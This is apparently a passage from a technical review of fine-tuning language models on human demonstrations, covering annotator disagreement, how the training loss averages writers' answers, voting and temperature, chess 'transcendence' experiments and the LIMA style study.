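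Xu and colleagues give an example from a dataset where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence is that technological advances generally come in waves, and the second is that advances in electronics do. Eighty-two people said that the second follows from the first, 17 said that it may or may not be true, and one said that it contradicts the first. A majority vote records only the most common answer, although the 17 have a point, because electronics could be an exception to a general rule. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting a wider range of people and publishing each person's judgment, not just the average or the most common one.

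Keeping individual judgments helps only if the training method can use them. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which learn from people's preferences how to score responses. Standard models strongly favoured one response where people had disagreed, even when trained on every individual judgment. A version that predicted a range of scores for each response was better at identifying pairs of responses that people disagreed about.

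Disagreement is a particular problem for demonstrations because supervised fine-tuning doesn't account for it. If 60% of writers help with the video game and 40% refuse, the tuned model may refuse some users by chance. At a temperature near zero, it may instead help everyone, so the minority's view has no effect on its responses.

Capturing the range of views is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens or even hundreds of people for a single item. At 15 minutes per answer, a hundred demonstrations for one prompt would take 25 hours. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that preserving variation costs more and that separating it from error remains hard. Asking people for their reasons helps, but does not always show whether a difference is variation or error.

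When only one response can be given, Xu and colleagues propose preserving the disagreement in the reasoning. A court does this when it issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting judges' opinions. An assistant can likewise make a recommendation and explain why some experts would reject it. Writers can produce such demonstrations by following a single set of guidelines, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Xu and colleagues are also concerned mainly with preference data, where it is easier to keep several people's judgments of the same item.

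The case for holding demonstrations to one standard is strongest where giving users different answers could harm them, as with refusals and medical warnings. It is much weaker for matters of taste, such as how to open an answer, where a developer gains little from making every writer do the same thing. A developer that sets a standard can still store the rejected answers and the writers' reasons separately from the training set. If several good writers keep objecting to the same rule, the developer can reconsider it and will already have examples of the alternative.

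## What does a model learn when many different answers are acceptable?

If writers may recommend either salt or vinegar for a wine stain, the training set will contain several good answers to nearly the same question. The model has to divide its probability among them, and the loss function determines how.

### The average of the writers

Suppose $k$ writers answer a prompt $x$. Writer $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the demonstrations for that prompt, and gives the answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. A demonstration picked at random then contains the answer $y$ with probability

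$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,f_i(y\mid x),$$

which is the weighted average of the writers' answer distributions. If the model gives each answer the probability $q(y\mid x)$, its average loss on this prompt splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y \bar f\log q \;=\; -\sum_y \bar f\log \bar f \;+\; \sum_y \bar f\log\frac{\bar f}{q}.$$

The first part depends only on how varied the writers' answers are, so training cannot change it. The second part, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, can't be negative. This follows from the fact that $\log z\le z-1$ for any positive $z$, which gives

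$$\sum_y \bar f\log\frac{q}{\bar f}\;\le\;\sum_y \bar f\left(\frac{q}{\bar f}-1\right)\;\le\;0.$$

The divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $\bar f$ for every answer, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities exactly match the writers' average.

For example, suppose 70% of the demonstrations about wine stains recommend salt and 30% recommend vinegar. A model that gives salt a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. At 50% the average loss is 0.69, and at 99% it is 1.39, because each vinegar demonstration then has a loss of 4.6. Training therefore discourages the model from always recommending the same remedy, even though a user needs only one.

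*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that learn chess from human games, starts from this result. It assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, and an equal chance that each expert answers any given prompt. Real campaigns meet none of these assumptions. A person's weight in the average can vary a great deal by subject, so someone who wrote 5% of a dataset but 60% of its laundry answers has a weight of 0.6 on laundry. Most prompts also have only one demonstration, so the model has to estimate the average from similar prompts.

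Long demonstrations contribute more terms to the loss, which matters for real models because they can't fit everything and have to compromise. A model with unlimited capacity could match the writers' average after every possible beginning of an answer, so the length of the demonstrations wouldn't matter.

### Inferring the writer from the text so far

The average above is an average of whole answers. A model produces one token at a time, and it would write badly if it mixed all the writers' habits afresh at each token. The same algebra shows that it should not. The probability of the next token is the probability of the text including that token, divided by the probability of the text without it. Applying this to $\bar f$ gives

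$$\bar f(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\sum_i P(i\mid x,y_{<t})\,f_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where

$$P(i\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{w_i\,f_i(y_{<t}\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,f_j(y_{<t}\mid x)}.$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that writer $i$ produced the text so far. The writers' shares are the starting weights, and each new token shifts weight towards the writers who would have been likely to write it.

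Suppose two equally common writers open with "Certainly" 80% and 10% of the time. The model should use that opening 45% of the time. After it has done so, the probability that the first writer is at work rises from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.1}\approx 0.89.$$

If the first writer numbers the steps in 90% of answers and the second in 20%, regardless of how the answer opens, the chance of numbered steps is 55% before the answer begins. It rises to 82% after "Certainly" and falls to 33% after any other opening. The model's answers will therefore mostly resemble one writer's or the other's, and few will blend the two.

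This requires text that reveals its writer, and the short explanations in Chen and colleagues' study often did reveal theirs. But the study's shared models mostly failed to imitate a named writer, so small models trained on little data can fall well short of the ideal.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how closely transformers, the type of network behind current language models, approach ideal predictions on artificial data. In their simplest experiment, a model saw sequences of tosses from coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Each sequence came from one coin, and the model was not told which. This is a simple version of the two-writer problem. After one head, by Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is the 80% one is 0.8, and the probability of another head is 0.68. A transformer with only two layers followed the Bayesian predictions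 closely throughout.

In a harder experiment, each sequence came from one of three families of random processes with 64 symbols. The ideal predictor weighs the three families by how well each explains the sequence so far, just as the formula above weighs writers. After four tokens, two-layer models lost about 0.02 bits per token more than this predictor, and four-layer models lost between 0.003 and 0.005 bits more. (A bit is a unit of loss, and a fair coin toss costs one.)

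Small models did much worse when the pattern was hidden. In one set of sequences, each symbol stood for a pair of independent parts, under a code that changed from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the code and all the probabilities. For two-layer models the gap was about 0.14, roughly the same as for a method that doesn't use the hidden parts. For eight-layer models with more training, it was 0.040. These results show that transformers can infer a hidden source, but not how well a tuned assistant does it, because writers' habits are subtler than any of these patterns and a fine-tuning set is far smaller than Feder and Urbanke's supply of sequences.

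### When the model's own words mislead it

For style, it doesn't matter that the model produced "Certainly" itself. Sampling one token at a time from these probabilities gives the same spread of answers as picking a writer at random and having that person write the whole answer. Mistakes will cluster as they do in the human data. Suppose half the answers come from a writer who makes an error in 2% of sentences, and half from a writer who makes one in 20%. The chance of an error in the first sentence is 11%. If that sentence has an error, the careless writer is the more likely source, and the chance of an error in the next sentence is 18%.

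Training on demonstrations fails when an answer depends on information the writer had and the model lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of this learns that each box is the right choice half the time, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half.

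The same thing could happen with demonstrations. Suppose writers at a pharmacy check the shelf before they answer customers, and in about half their answers they tell the customer that a medicine is in stock and when to collect it. A model tuned on these answers, but without access to the shelf, will output "in stock" about half the time and include a collection time, even though nobody has checked.

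Ortega and colleagues show that a model should treat its own outputs as choices, which are not evidence of where the prize is, and learn only from what happens next. Standard fine-tuning does not make this distinction. But the problem largely disappears if the model has the information the writer had, so the pharmacy could put the stock list in the prompt of every demonstration.

### Why averaging is more dangerous for robots

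Robots also learn from human demonstrations, and for them an average can be disastrous. Suppose half the drivers in a training set steer 30 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 30 degrees right. A common training method makes the robot output a single angle $m$ and penalises the square of its distance from the driver's angle $a$. The average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-m)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(a)+\big(\mathbb{E}[a]-m\big)^2,$$

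which is lowest when $m$ is the mean angle. The mean of 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right is straight ahead, into the obstacle.

A language model avoids this because its outputs are separate tokens with no midpoint between them. It can assign "salt" a probability of 70% and "vinegar" 30%, and the software then picks one. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that the problem comes from forcing a robot to output one number, or one bell curve around a number. Robots can instead learn to sample from several possible actions.

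In *ElevateHead*, Yang (2026) tested this in a simulated task where the demonstrations showed two ways around an obstacle. Methods that sampled one of the two ways succeeded 72 percentage points more often than a method that output a compromise between them. The advantage disappeared when the average of the two paths also reached the goal, and it shrank when the robot's starting position partly indicated which way to go.

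With sampling, a robot that chooses again at every step can switch routes halfway. Yang's solution is to choose once and keep to that choice. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026), the robot similarly selects a passage first and then an action that suits it. Language models get much of this consistency without a separate selection step because each new token depends on the whole answer so far, so once an answer mentions "salt", instructions for vinegar become unlikely.

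Averaging between acceptable answers has made a car swerve on real roads, though the evidence is slight. In *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023), a car whose model output a single steering angle swerved towards side roads on 89% of passes through difficult sections. Most of the models that could represent several options swerved on 33% to 44% of passes. The test covered only three difficult sections, with three runs per model, and the models that swerved less did not need fewer human interventions over the whole route.

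The obstacle example is also less typical of robotics than its popularity suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 28 standard benchmarks and found that the ability to represent several valid actions did not explain why sampling methods succeed. On three tasks, replacing a sampled action with the average of 64 samples lowered the success rate by only two to four percentage points. The large advantage Yang reported did not reappear on other tasks either.

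### Does a model need to match its writers?

Language models avoid the obstacle, but part of their training still goes toward reproducing how often each writer says "Certainly". A user who asks how to remove a stain needs one good answer, and does not benefit from a model that recommends salt and vinegar in the same proportions as the writers did. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of fine-tuning on that observation.

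They treat each question $x$ as a context, drawn at random from some pool, and each complete answer $y$ as a single action. An unknown rule $r_\star(x,y)$ equals 1 if the answer deserves full credit and 0 if it does not. Each question therefore has a set of correct answers,

$$\sigma_\star(x)=\{y: r_\star(x,y)=1\},$$

which may be enormous. In the simplest case the writer always picks from this set, in any manner. The learner sees $m$ questions with one answer each and never sees the rule. It succeeds if its share of correct answers on new questions is within $\varepsilon$ of the writer's.

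To learn from demonstrations when many different answers are acceptable, a model needs some assumption about what it is looking for. The usual assumption is that the writer's whole pattern of answers belongs to a limited list $\Pi$ of possible patterns. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the rule for correctness belongs to a limited list $\mathcal R$. For example, a learner needs only the rules of proof to recognise a valid proof, but it would need to know a student's preferences in notation, wording and spacing to predict that student's proof exactly.

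The second assumption is much weaker. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each. A single rule can specify all the correct answers. But even if every writer chooses evenly among some favourites, there are seven possible sets of favourites for each question, and therefore $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, possible writers. Conversely, if there are only a few possible writers and all their answers are correct, a short list of rules is enough, with one rule per writer that counts an answer as correct if that writer might give it.

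Minimising the training loss amounts to ordinary likelihood maximisation, which works well if the list of writers is short. For a writer who is always correct, the error falls in proportion to $\log|\Pi|/m$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of writers on the list. Likelihood maximisation can fail if only the list of rules is short.

### Two ways for likelihood to fail

The first counterexample has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules. Under the first rule only 0 is correct, and under the second both are. The first rule is the true one, so the answer in every demonstration is 0. A model that answers 0 to every question in the demonstrations and 1 to every other question fits the data perfectly, so no model has a higher likelihood. Its answers are also all correct under the second rule, which is consistent with every demonstration. But with 1,000 demonstrations and a pool of 100,000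 equally likely questions, this model is right at most 1% of the time.

A model that answers 0 everywhere has the same likelihood as the bad model. A real network trained on a thousand zeros would almost certainly answer 0 to the next question, because networks tend to generalise simple patterns. The example shows only that the loss alone does not guarantee this.

In the second counterexample, the bad model does have the higher likelihood. There is one question, and the writer always gives the same answer, $y^\star$. Rule A accepts $y^\star$ and 99 other answers. Rule B, the true one, accepts $y^\star$ and a different set of 100 answers. To keep the list of models as short as the list of rules, the learner considers only one model per rule. Each model gives equal probability to every answer its rule accepts.

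| | Answers accepted | Probability of $y^\star$ | Likelihood of $m$ demonstrations | Share correct under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model for rule A | 100 | 1/100 | $(1/100)^m$ | 1% |
| Model for rule B | 101 | 1/101 | $(1/101)^m$ | 100% |

Rule A's model always has the higher likelihood because it spreads its probability over one fewer answer, and its advantage grows with more data. After 1,000 demonstrations, the likelihood of model A is about 21,000 times that of model B, even though 99 of model A's 100 answers are wrong. A learner that only repeated $y^\star$ would always be right.

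Both examples are consistent with the derivation at the start of this section, which assumed enough data and capacity. The first example lacks data, because most questions never appear in training. The second lacks capacity, because neither permitted model can represent a writer who always says the same thing.

### A learner that weighs rules instead of writers

Joshi and colleagues' alternative gives every candidate rule a weight, starting at 1. For each question in the training set, it does the following.

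1. It chooses the answer whose supporters, the rules that accept it, have the largest total weight.
2. It looks at the writer's answer, which may be quite different from its own. It never finds out whether its own answer was correct.
3. It sets the weight of every rule that rejects the writer's answer to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the writer's answer but rejects its own, and leaves the remaining weights alone.

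In both counterexamples, this learner immediately picks the answer that every rule accepts, which is the right one.

Step 4 doubles the weights as a precaution, even though the learner has no evidence that its answer was wrong. If one of the doubled rules is true, the learner has just made a mistake, and the extra weight gives that rule more influence next time.

The proof that this works is short. The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the rules that accept only its answer weigh at least as much as the rules that accept only the writer's. The first group drops to zero and the second doubles, so the total weight never rises above its starting value, the number of rules $|\mathcal R|$. The true rule never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total. Therefore

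$$2^M\le|\mathcal R|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le\log_2|\mathcal R|.$$

With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. Without the doubling, the procedure is a majority vote among the surviving rules, and for some lists of a million rules it makes nearly half a million mistakes.

To answer new questions, the learner picks a random point in its training run and uses the weights from that moment. If the writer is always correct, the number of demonstrations it needs is on the order of

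$$\frac{\log|\mathcal R|+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of an unlucky training set. The size of the set of correct answers does not appear, so a question with a million good answers is no harder than a question with two. If the writer makes mistakes, the learner uses gentler updates, because a single wrong demonstration would otherwise eliminate the true rule. Its guarantee is then to come within $\varepsilon$ of the writer's own success rate, and the $\varepsilon$ in the formula becomes $\varepsilon^2$.

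Joshi and colleagues also give a case where every answer to every question is correct. A learner then needs no data to answer well, but no number of demonstrations will let it predict which answers a particular writer would favour on questions it has not seen.

The theory is persuasive for mathematics and code, where one correct answer is as good as another. It fits creative requests less well because each answer is scored separately, so a model that gave every user the same excellent poem would earn full marks. Contested questions are also difficult. For these, Joshi and colleagues suggest a fuller answer that conveys the uncertainty instead of one that copies the proportions of opinion among the writers. Xu and colleagues similarly propose preserving disagreement within the reasoning of a single response.

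### Imperfect writers and second answers

Ignoring constants, the change from $1/\varepsilon$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$ raises the number of demonstrations needed at $\varepsilon=0.01$ from 100 to 10,000. In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove that a learner limited to one answer cannot avoid this increase in general, but a learner allowed two answers can.

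Their example has one question and two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, only one of which is correct. The writer gives the correct one with probability $\tfrac12+2\varepsilon$, which is 52% when $\varepsilon=0.01$. To come within one percentage point of the writer's accuracy, the learner has to be right at least 51% of the time. A coin toss is right only 50% of the time, so the learner must find out which answer the writer favours.

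With 100 demonstrations, the writer's count of correct answers will typically differ from the expected 52 by about 5, so the wrong answer is more common roughly a third of the time. With 10,000 demonstrations, the expected count is 5,200 and the typical difference is 50, so the wrong answer would be more common in only about one in 30,000 training sets. A learner that copies the writer's frequencies has the same problem, because its own share of correct answers must reach 51%, and with 100 demonstrations the observed share can easily be 47%.

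If the learner may return two answers and only the better one counts, it can return both $a$ and $b$ and always be right, so it needs no demonstrations in this example. With many questions and many possible answers, it still has to learn which answers to include, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma describe this as replacing an estimation problem with a coverage problem.

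For a learner that returns $k\ge 2$ answers, the requirement is on the order of

$$\frac1\varepsilon\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{\log k}+\log\frac1\delta\right),$$

however poor the writer is. Most of the benefit comes with the second answer. Going from 2 answers to 16 divides the term for the number of rules by four, but leaves the dependence on $\varepsilon$ unchanged. If the learner must do well under every candidate rule at once, even that further gain can disappear, although the benefit of the second answer remains. And if the writer never makes mistakes, one answer already achieves $1/\varepsilon$, so the second answer mainly makes up for bad demonstrations.

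Their learner resembles Joshi and colleagues'. It first picks the answer that satisfies the rules with the greatest total weight. It picks each further answer the same way, but counts only the rules that none of its earlier answers satisfy. It multiplies a rule's weight by $1+k/4$ if only the writer's answer satisfies the rule, and by 3/4 if only the learner's answers do. No weight reaches zero, so a wrong demonstration can't eliminate the true rule.

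The saving depends on having a way to recognise the better answer. A programmer can run two candidate programs against a set of tests, but two conflicting lists of side effects don't help a patient who can't tell which is correct. Chakraborty and Ma score the best of the $k$ answers and leave the effect of an imperfect selector for later work. A scoring model can choose among the candidates, as Meta's did for Llama 3, but training one also requires data.

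In this example, a learner with enough data to identify the more common answer can be right 100% of the time by always giving it, while the writer is right 52% of the time. Sampling at a temperature near zero has this effect because it amounts to taking a majority vote.

### Could anyone train a model this way?

Both learners show what is possible in principle, but neither is a practical training method. Their guarantees apply only when the learner has a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one, and nobody has such a list for medical advice or essay feedback.

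Joshi and colleagues suggest that each rule could be a neural network that scores answers. The list of rules would then contain every possible setting of the network's parameters. A network with a billion parameters of 32 bits each has up to $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ settings, and the learner keeps a separate weight for each, so no computer could run it. The learner must also find the best-supported answer among all possible texts at every step, and Chakraborty and Ma leave open whether their guarantees would hold if this search were approximate.

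The bounds are also far too loose to guide how many demonstrations to collect for a list of that size. The logarithm of the number of settings is 32 billion, so coming within 10% of an always-correct writer would take hundreds of billions of demonstrations, ignoring constant factors, yet 27,540 were enough for Meta to fine-tune Llama 2. The bounds cover the worst case and ignore what the base model learned before fine-tuning, which presumably explains the gap. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to include that knowledge.

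The learners also do not use information about who wrote each demonstration, which algorithms for estimating each writer's skill rely on. They treat all the writers as a single demonstrator with one success rate, so they cannot distinguish a set written half by experts and half by careless writers from one written entirely by mediocre writers if the mixture of answers is the same.

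## Can a model do better than the people who wrote its examples?

Meta's Llama 2 team concluded that a tuned model cannot write better than the best of the people who wrote its examples. However, in *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues worked out when a model can outperform everyone who supplied its data, and tested their answer on chess.

### Sampling and voting

A model that matches the writers' average and samples from it at a temperature of 1 is right as often as the writers are on average. If $R(f)$ is the share of answers that $f$ gets right, and $k$ writers are equally likely to answer any prompt, then

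$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

A model trained on examples from three writers who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time is right 70% of the time, less often than the best writer.

At a temperature near zero, the model in effect gives the writers' most common answer, as if they had voted. Suppose ten writers each give a one-word answer to the same question:

| The ten answers | Sampling is right | The vote is right |
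|---|---|---|
| Six right, four wrong in different ways | 60% of the time | Always |
| Four right, six wrong in different ways | 40% of the time | Always |
| Four right, six with the same wrong answer | 40% of the time | Never |

The right answer wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. But if the same six of the ten writers are right about everything, the vote only matches those six. It can do better than every writer only if each of them is wrong on some questions where the vote is right.

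Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote beats both a single writer whose mistakes are random and a group of specialists who guess at random outside their subjects. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers, and a writer knows the right one 10% of the time and otherwise picks any of the 100 at random. The right answer then has a probability of 10.9%, and each wrong one has 0.9%, so the vote is always right. Ten specialists who each know one subject in ten and guess about the rest produce the same percentages.

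### The chess experiment

Chess is a convenient test because ratings measure players' skill. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games played in 2023 on the website Lichess. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500. The models learned from written records of the moves, without the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. The team rated the models by having them play 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels. A model lost the game if it failed five times to produce a legal move.

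At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. That is a large gain for the first model, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The gain came disproportionately from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This pattern would make sense if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and different players make different blunders.

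Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players' moves were most varied in the dataset capped at 1000 and least varied in the one capped at 1500. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who does the same.

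This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the players' skill changed along with it. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. No model got far beyond a rating of 1500, which may be the limit for a small network that isn't given the board position. Varying the diversity of the data while keeping the players' skill constant would help settle this.

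Other chess models show a similar pattern. Lichess's *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* describes a family of models, each trained on games by players in a narrow range of ratings. Each model plays better than the players it was trained on, and the article compares the weakest model to a committee of 1100-rated players who average out their individual mistakes.

The benefit seems to be smaller at expert level. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on 91 million games labelled with the players' ratings. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at 2136 when it sampled its moves, and at 2260 when it always played the most probable move for a 2500-rated player. It matched its opponents only when it also searched through possible future moves. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network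 that predicts their moves without calculating probably can't reproduce enough of their good moves for those moves to come out as the most probable.

### Shared mistakes and specialists

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied facts stated in sentences rather than chess. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated writers who each knew part of it, and tuned small language models on paragraphs by these writers. With 100 writers who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent mistakes, a model at a temperature of zero got more than 80% right. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to the writers'.

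Real people often share misconceptions, and then adding writers may not help. *Odds Law* proves this for majority votes. Let $S$ stand for circumstances that affect all the writers, such as a misleading web page, and let $p(S)$ be the chance that a writer is right in those circumstances. As *Odds Law* (2026) shows, with more and more writers,

$$P(\text{majority wrong})\to P\big(p(S)<\tfrac12\big).$$

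If misleading pages push writers below 50% on 15% of questions, a large enough group will get about 15% of questions wrong, and more writers won't change that. Weaker links between writers also reduce the value of a large group. If the correlation between their errors is $\gamma$, the votes of $n$ writers are only as steady as those of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent writers. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand writers are worth about ten.

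When AI models share mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting offered no way to identify which one. Human writers may share fewer mistakes than these models do.

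Abreu and colleagues describe a way around shared misconceptions, which is for people to write mostly about what they know. Suppose a pharmacist and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If they split every subject equally, a model that samples from their average is also right 70% of the time. But if each writes 90% of the demonstrations in their own field, the model is right

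$$0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.5=86\%$$

of the time. It beats both of them even at a temperature of 1, because they are no longer equally likely to answer every prompt. In Abreu and colleagues' simulations, writers who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts could produce a model with nearly perfect accuracy, if there were enough of them and they kept to their subjects. A collection campaign can encourage this by sending prompts to people in the right field and letting others skip them.

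Another option is to label each example with its source. In a simulated task, *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026) trained models on data in which experts supplied only 0.5% of the examples. Models trained with labels produced the best sequence of steps 30% of the time when the prompt asked for an expert's sequence. Models trained without labels almost never did, and their success rose only in proportion to the experts' share of the data. However, the models trained with labels failed completely when the prompt did not ask for an expert's sequence.

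A model can also combine facts that no single writer knew together. If one writer knows where a person was born and another knows which country that town is in, a model might work out the person's country of birth. Abreu and colleagues' model did this for 34% of such questions, compared with 20% for simple guesswork. Rewording the paragraphs in varied ways raised the figure to 37%. The figure rose above 60% when the model was made to state the intermediate fact first, probably because it then only had to recall two facts in turn.

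### When wording splits the vote

Players who agree on a chess move write it the same way, but writers who agree on a fact can phrase it in many ways. Suppose ten writers answer the prompt "Does metformin often cause low blood sugar when taken by itself?" Six correctly say that it does not, each in different words, and four write an identical wrong sentence. Software that counts exact matches would select the wrong answer, while software that groups answers by meaning would select the correct one.

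| Six correct answers | Four wrong answers | Most probable whole answer | Most probable token each time | Vote by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six wordings that all begin with "No" | "Yes, it does." | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Six wordings with different first words | "Yes, it does." | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Three of "No, rarely." and three of "It rarely does." | "It often does." | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

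Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how different strings for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", take probability from each other. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this cannot change a model's choice if the other wordings have less probability in total than the gap between the top two options. In the first two rows of the table, the wrong sentence is 30 percentage points more probable than any one correct wording, but the other five correct wordings total 50%, so the competition can change the model's choice.

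Picking one token at a time can avoid the problem because it pools all the answers that begin the same way. In the first row, the model picks "No", which has a probability of 60%. In the last row, the model picks "It", which has a probability of 70%, and this eliminates the three correct answers that begin with "No". Four of the remaining seven answers continue with "often", so the model gives the wrong answer even though most writers were right. A guideline to begin every answer to a yes-or-no question with "Yes" or "No" would prevent both failures.

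Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, express the difference between the two methods as an exponent. Let $p(v,c)$ be the probability of an answer that starts with token $v$ and continues with $c$, and let $\alpha=1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The weight on $v$ is

$$\Big(\sum_c p(v,c)\Big)^{\alpha}\ \text{token by token,}\qquad \sum_c p(v,c)^{\alpha}\ \text{for whole answers.}$$

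In their example, one answer has a probability of 40%, and two others, which share a different first token, have 25% each. With $\alpha=2$, the token-by-token weights are 0.16 for the single answer's first token and 0.25 for the shared one, which favors the pair. The whole-answer weights are 0.16 for the single answer and 0.125 for the pair combined, which favors the single answer. Working token by token is better if the pair are two wordings of the truth, but worse if they are different mistakes that happen to begin alike.

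Karan and Du report better reasoning when software approximates the whole-answer method. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to follow the method more faithfully and found only erratic gains over ordinary low temperature, limited to certain models and tasks. At its extreme, the method always chooses the single most probable output, which can fail badly. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) notes that a translation model's most probable output is often an empty string, although the model rarely produces one when sampling.

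### Voting on final answers

A more direct solution is to sample many answers and choose the most common conclusion. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) does this for problems with a short final answer, ignoring differences in the working. If a model has learned to give each answer as often as the writers did, this will usually produce the answer most writers gave. For the metformin question, where the writers split 60 to 40 in favor of the right answer, a majority of 25 samples would be right about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

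For prose, software has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, grouped answers by their embeddings and chose a typical one from the largest group. This beat choosing at random by up to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in programming. For summaries, it gained only about one point on a measure of word overlap, which can undervalue good paraphrases.

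In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) used a similar method with small tuned models. On 200 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 59% to 67.5%. On open-ended prompts from Dolly-15k, the best gain was 0.3 points out of 10. When they sampled eight answers to each open-ended prompt, typically 97% fell into one group, compared with 38% for the base model, so there was little left to vote on. Grouping by embedding can also hide disagreement, since answers that share a template but differ in substance, such as "It often does" and "It rarely does", may end up together.

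Ahmed and Elafifi found no measurable gain on questions that call for a factual answer in prose. Nearly all of these questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Voting should be least useful there because the mistakes are shared. But Ahmed and Elafifi used only 80 questions, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

### Are the best writers a limit?

Meta's claim holds for a model that has learned only from the demonstrations and samples from writers who are equally likely to answer every prompt. The claim fails for questions with one short correct answer when writers make different mistakes or when specialists answer only in their own fields. Real assistants also have two advantages that the chess models lacked. Their base models have learned from far more text than any writer has read, and training on rankings can reward answers that are better than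 any demonstration.

However, Meta was discussing the quality of writing, where following the majority can do harm. If one writer in ten explains compound interest brilliantly and the other nine give similar, adequate explanations, a model at a temperature near zero will give an adequate one. The best writer would then be better than the model, even though none of the writers made a mistake.

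## Does inconsistent style make a tuned model worse?

Writers' styles differ even when all their answers are correct, and developers often try to remove these differences before training. The evidence that this helps comes mainly from two projects. In one, researchers chose or wrote every answer to fit a single style, and in the other, a chatbot rewrote people's answers.

### A thousand answers in one style

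In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples. They took 750 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a fiction forum on Reddit, adapted 50 from an existing collection, and wrote 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but uniform answers. From Stack Exchange, they kept only answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters that did not use "I" or "my" or refer to other answers. In the wikiHow articles, they replaced "This article" with "The following answer". They wrote their own answers in one tone and often acknowledged the question first. They report that this format generally helped in early experiments, but give no figures.

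People judged the tuned model's responses at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the best model, in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of a model tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. However, the 1,000 examples differed from other training sets in much more than style.

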